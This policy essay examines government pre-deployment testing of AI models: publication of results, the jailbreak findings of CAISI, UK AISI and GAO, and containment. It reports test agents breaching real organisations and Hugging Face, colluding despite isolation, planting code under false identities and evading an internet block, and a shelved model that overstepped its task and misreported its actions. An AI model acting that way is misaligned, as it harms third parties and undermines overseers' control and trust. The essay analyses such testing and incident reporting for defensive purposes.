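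Most of that problem comes from publishing the range. If the government kept the tasks secret and published only the rule of three in ten, the developer would not know which step to sabotage. It could still train Heron to do worse at hacking in general, but that would make the model less dangerous. A public threshold might help attackers a little, because a model just under it would be more likely to go on sale without special restrictions, but they could learn much the same by trying the model.

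Whether to publish a model's scores depends on whether people can already use the model. Before release, or while a developer restricts a model to a few partners, criminals can't easily measure its abilities themselves. A report that it is better at hacking than any other model tested could lead them to try to steal from its developer. After general release, a criminal with an account can run his own tests, but a small hospital has neither the skill nor the time, so keeping the score secret hurts the hospital more than the criminal.

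A Pentagon official defended the removal of the weapons reports by arguing that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine them into a detailed profile of American weaknesses. Adversaries could do the same with a long series of reports on which defences stop which models. This is a reason to remove details about defences, but not to withhold the fact that Heron finished a range six times in ten.

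Companies may give CAISI less access if they expect it to publish embarrassing results, and CAISI has no power to demand more. But Anthropic kept working with CAISI after the embarrassing 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Secret results are also easy to ignore. If CAISI warned that Heron was dangerous and officials did nothing, the public might never find out. Mistakes are harder to catch too, because outsiders can't compare a secret result with another tester's. Readers could make that comparison when CAISI and UK AISI separately published results on how far Chinese models trail in cyber skills.

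Secrecy about the reasons for government decisions can also hurt business, five Democratic senators argued in August, after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market. They warned that customers who fear sudden interruptions from a "black-box" process may switch to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

### Publishing part of a result

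In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. CAISI could divide its test reports the same way.

The joint report on Kimi K3 is an example of a partial release. It gave the Chinese model's individual results on UK AISI's cyber range but reported the leading American models' results only as a group. Readers could see how far ahead the American models were, but a bank choosing between two of them could not tell from the report which was riskier.

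Officials can also use summaries to publish favorable results and leave out the rest. A fixed form would make that harder. For Heron, it could state which version CAISI tested and when, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts Heron made and how many succeeded. CAISI would publish the same form for every model, including those that did badly.

Delaying publication works well for weaknesses that a developer can fix. If CAISI told Heron's developer about a jailbreak on 20 March, it could publish the details 90 days later, on 18 June, following the usual convention for software flaws. The date should be automatic unless someone gives a written reason for an extension. The June halt in publishing was supposed to last while agencies carried out an order, but CAISI was still not publishing five months later. A delay works less well for a dangerous ability that no patch can remove, because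 the details could still help attackers when the delay ends.

Reviewers with security clearances could check the parts that must stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for outside assessors would do this for the classified benchmark, and cleared members of Congress and their staff could read the annexes. But a hospital would learn nothing from a secret review, so the reviewers should also be free to say publicly whether they found the results sound.

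CAISI could publish old tasks once it has replaced them. Experts could then look for errors in how it builds tests, and developers would gain little from training on tasks that CAISI no longer uses.

In November the Trump administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement to settle a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials had described the still unpublished framework as unclassified, so the risk of helping attackers is a weak reason to withhold all of it.

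The easiest first step would be for CAISI to publish a list of the models it has tested and the test dates, adding each model once it is on general sale. The list would contain no tasks, scores or attack methods, but a hospital could use it to check whether government testers had examined Heron.

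## What testing has caught and what it has missed

Evidence that testing works has to show that finding a problem led to a change, and that the change lowered the risk of harm. Even a full list of the models CAISI has tested would not show this. Suppose CAISI's staff find a jailbreak that gets working attack code out of Heron, the invented model, and the developer adds a filter. The test has worked only if the developer would not have added the filter anyway and attackers then get less help from Heron.

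The public cases get to different points along that chain:

| Case | Tester | Change that followed | Evidence that harm became less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in classified US systems, 2026 | Anthropic and US intelligence agencies | Not public | None public |
| GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, 2026 | UK AISI | None publicly linked to the test | None public |
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Fixed within one business day | The fix itself |
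| Anthropic's jailbreak filters, 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Patches and a redesign | Anthropic's description |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | UK AISI | Several fixes | UK AISI's opinion, as OpenAI reports it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI shelved the release | Customers did not get the model |

### Weaknesses that the companies fixed

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that government testers had found in their products. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a customer's behalf. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. CAISI's staff at first thought other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent itself,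 which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The quick fix removed a definite danger, but it wasn't a success for pre-deployment evaluation. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's staff understand how the product worked, but they attacked the released version. Customers were apparently using it with both flaws until CAISI reported them.

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including prototypes that OpenAI had not yet made public. UK AISI staff would try to get past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and the staff would try again. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week.

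The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters. OpenAI reconfigured the product, trained some of its filters further and corrected how it enforced its policies.

It is harder to establish how much these changes reduced the risk. OpenAI reports that UK AISI concluded the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, building a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. That is a good reason to think the risk fell, but it is a tester's opinion reported by the company it tested. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had deep access, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote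 Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI worked with both companies to identify security problems. Both statements refer readers to the companies for details, and neither includes a measurement, such as how many hours the testers needed to break the safeguards in May and in August.

UK AISI's staff also had advantages that a criminal lacks. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. Some of the weaknesses they found would have been much harder for anyone else to reach, so fixing those probably prevented less harm than would be expected from the number of reports.

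Anthropic described similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers. CAISI and UK AISI found weaknesses before and after deployment, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters. After one universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. A redesign is better evidence of the testers' influence than a patch, since it takes much more work. But Anthropic gave no figures comparing the new design with the old one. Safeguards also need repeated testing. Nine months later, researchers at Amazon got around some of the protections on Fable 5, a model that government testers had attacked before its launch.

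Both companies chose what to publish and had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. But OpenAI is unlikely to have invented its admission that outsiders could have taken over its customers' sessions, because it reflects badly on the company.

### Findings without a known result

Other findings have not led to any publicly known change. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation. Such attacks involve tampering with software that other people then install. The Next Web's September 2026 article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched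 off, and had not asked for the attacks.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. It had slowed the release because of the model's cyber capabilities, but there is no public sign that UK AISI's finding influenced that decision. The filters in the customer version may stop much of this behaviour, but the simulation did not measure that.

The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* cites an unnamed US official, who said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used Mythos in an exercise to search for flaws and that it had found some in highly sensitive government systems. If the agencies fixed them, this could be one of the most valuable results of working with a developer. The public is unlikely to learn whether they did, because the government has good reason to keep the repairs secret.

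### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a test stopping a release came from a developer's own testing and, as far as is publicly known, did not depend on a government tester. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its permitted task and did not accurately report its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

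GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. But it was better at persisting with difficult work, which customers want. Jain described a trade-off between safety and persistence. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but if it never gives up, it may carry on when it should have asked for permission.

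OpenAI gave up a product launch just before its annual developer conference, which a company would not normally do for a problem it considered trivial. That makes the decision stronger evidence of a serious problem than a fix that took one day. But OpenAI was also dealing with several security incidents and a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general wanted a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Without those pressures, the same test results might have led to a different decision.

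Shelving the release protected customers from this version of the model, but OpenAI still has it and plans to train it further for later GPT-6 models, Asianet Newsable reports. Jain said that OpenAI holds models it releases to users to a particularly high standard, which implies a lower one for models it uses only internally. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the best AI capabilities are in undisclosed models that only company staff can use, and calls this a loophole in government testing. A shelved model can also go unreviewed if the review is tied to release.

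### The covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, tested how publicly available chatbots respond to a user with violent plans. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November, reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each produced information that someone could use in an attack. Investigators obtained it in less than 12 hours on each platform.

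GAO used survey and web-traffic data to identify the most popular platforms. It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran each test once. The companies did not know about the tests, so the investigators faced the same safeguards as an ordinary customer. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

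The requests triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, deleted material or a suspended account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. They then checked the information through research, site visits and expert interviews, and GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable. GAO did not publish the techniques in detail or disclose which platform had produced which result.

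GAO agreed with Anthropic that four tests were too few for statistical conclusions or for comparing the platforms, according to MeriTalk. The investigators had also assembled the plans themselves, partly from outside sources and their own experience. They could not safely test every instruction, and some of the chatbots' answers contained errors, such as inaccurate maps, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports. The tests are still good evidence that determined customers could defeat the safeguards that spring, because one success is enough to show it was possible.

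GAO's tests are much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots helped. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured what the investigators could have done without a chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet its summary claims that the platforms assembled the plans in hours "rather than weeks or months". The tests support only the first part of that claim. GAO could repeat the exercise with a second team that has only a search engine.

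All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said that its moderation varies by type of account and that paid American accounts like GAO's carry a lower risk, but an attacker could also be an American with a paid account.

OpenAI gave the most detailed reply. It questioned how much of the plan had come from ChatGPT and how much from the investigators. It also took the requests that had produced 325 responses and ran them again on the newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses had broken its policies, and Astra refused the requests that had produced them. GAO did not verify these results.

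Three failures in 325 is less than 1%, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each request had the same independent chance of getting a forbidden answer, someone who sent 100 requests would get at least one about 60% of the time (1 − (322/325)¹⁰⁰). In practice, people learn from refusals, which improves their chances, while account bans reduce them. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

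It is less clear whether government testers missed anything. GAO ran its tests before the June executive order, and the review under that order covers only hacking ability. CAISI may also have warned the companies privately about similar weaknesses. In 2024, CAISI and UK AISI had reported that their testers could get around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, so the general problem was known. About 17 months later, well-known techniques still worked on newer models, so the companies had not fixed the problem well enough.

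GAO's report is also unlikely to force a change by itself. GAO normally recommends specific actions to federal agencies, but it made no recommendations here because it was examining private products. It shared its findings with the companies on request. Homeland Security Newswire describes chatbot safeguards as the first of several defences against an attack, and considers most of the others unfinished.

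### Attacks during training and testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The Free Press Journal attributes the breach to two models and Asianet Newsable to hundreds of agents, which can both be right because many agents can run on the same model. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other.

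OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Another OpenAI model got into an Australian health system database.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents affected three organisations and happened during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR.

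UK AISI, a government tester, had the same problem that month during the exercise in which it gave seven models internet access and switched off their cyber filters. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of the 122 attempts an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals don't give each model's rate, which also depends on how many attempts it made.

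In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public open-source project. UK AISI does not believe anyone was harmed. It could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. Its investigators pointed to several causes in the test itself: nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, the tasks were almost impossible, and nobody was monitoring the attempts as they happened.

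### Why a check at release comes too late

Suppose the AI model Heron breaks into a real hospital during an internal test on 10 February. If government testers get access on 1 March, they start 19 days after the attack. Even if they find every dangerous ability Heron has and the executives cancel the launch that same day, the hospital will already have lost its patients' data.

Moving the government test earlier would help, but it can't solve the whole problem. Someone has to run a new model to find out what it can do. The first people to run it have no test results to rely on, so their safety has to depend on where they run it.

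Cybersecurity tests add to the danger because testers give Heron hacking tools, remove its filters and tell it to break into something. This setup works well inside a sealed network but is dangerous if the network has a way out. Any harm from an escape should therefore be counted among the harms of testing. The published record so far contains no comparable incident at CAISI, but so few results have been published that this is weak evidence that its methods are safer.

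### Containment and incident reporting

Containment means limiting what a model can reach while people train or test it. After its incident, UK AISI concluded that testers should have to justify internet access in each case instead of granting it by default. It also recommended designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. Testers could give Heron saved copies of the web pages it needs. That would make the test less realistic, but it would keep Heron from reaching real hospitals.

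UK AISI also wants live monitoring that can block actions outside the test. Monitoring that only raises an alarm may be too slow. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint. If the system had cut the connection when it raised the alert, staff could have investigated without leaving the agent online. False alarms would interrupt harmless work, but that is acceptable for runs that involve hacking skills.

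After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it could add further precautions. Imperfect containment can still be useful, but a developer has little choice except to stop if it can't tell whether its containment works.

Incident reporting would help other testers avoid the same mistake. Anthropic's earliest incident happened more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had discovered it at the time and warned other developers and UK AISI, they could have checked their own networks before July. A useful report could be short:

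- which model was running, and on what task
- which control failed
- whom the agent reached
- how long staff took to notice and to stop it

None of these answers would have to reveal a working attack. UK AISI published a technical report within about a week of noticing its incident, so even a government body can realistically publish quickly.

State laws already require large developers to report certain serious incidents, but they don't treat testers such as UK AISI or METR as developers when they run someone else's model. A federal reporting scheme should cover testers too. It should also cover near misses, such as an agent that gets past one barrier and stops at the next, because they reveal weak barriers before anyone gets hurt. Companies would be more likely to report near misses if the information did not go straight to officials who could suspend their products.

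Reporting can't help the victim of the first incident, and a developer can report only what it notices. OpenAI took a week to connect the July attack to its own agents. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned after the UK AISI incident that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough.

### What the public cases can't measure

The most convincing evidence for government testing would come from comparing similar groups of models, one tested by the government and one not, but no such comparison exists. The five developers that NIST names as partners include most of the leading American companies, and another developer's model differs from theirs in its training, safeguards and customers. If the untested model caused more harm, any of those differences could explain it.

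There are also too few models for their safety records to settle whether testing prevents disasters. If each untested frontier model had a 5% chance of causing a major disaster, ten such models would still have about a 60% chance of causing none (0.95¹⁰). So if the government tested ten models and no disaster followed, that alone would not show whether the tests had prevented one.

The publicly known cases are also not a representative sample. The successes of 2025 are known mainly because companies described their own improvements, and the attack on Hugging Face became public because the victim noticed it. CAISI could have prevented or missed several serious problems since then without the public knowing, because its results are unpublished.

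Testers could measure some of the intermediate effects of testing without a comparison group. Before sharing its findings with Heron's developer, CAISI could set aside a random half of its jailbreaks and share only the rest. After the developer had strengthened the safeguards, CAISI would try the jailbreaks it had withheld. If those had stopped working too, the developer would have fixed more than the examples it was shown. This wouldn't show whether real attackers did less damage, but it would be better evidence about the safeguards than a company's statement that they had improved.

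Two independent testers could also estimate how many weaknesses they had both missed. Suppose CAISI finds 12 weaknesses in Heron, UK AISI finds 10, and six are on both lists. UK AISI has found half of CAISI's 12. If it also found about half of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different weaknesses, so about four would remain. This method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, both testers tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. The developer should therefore expect more than four.
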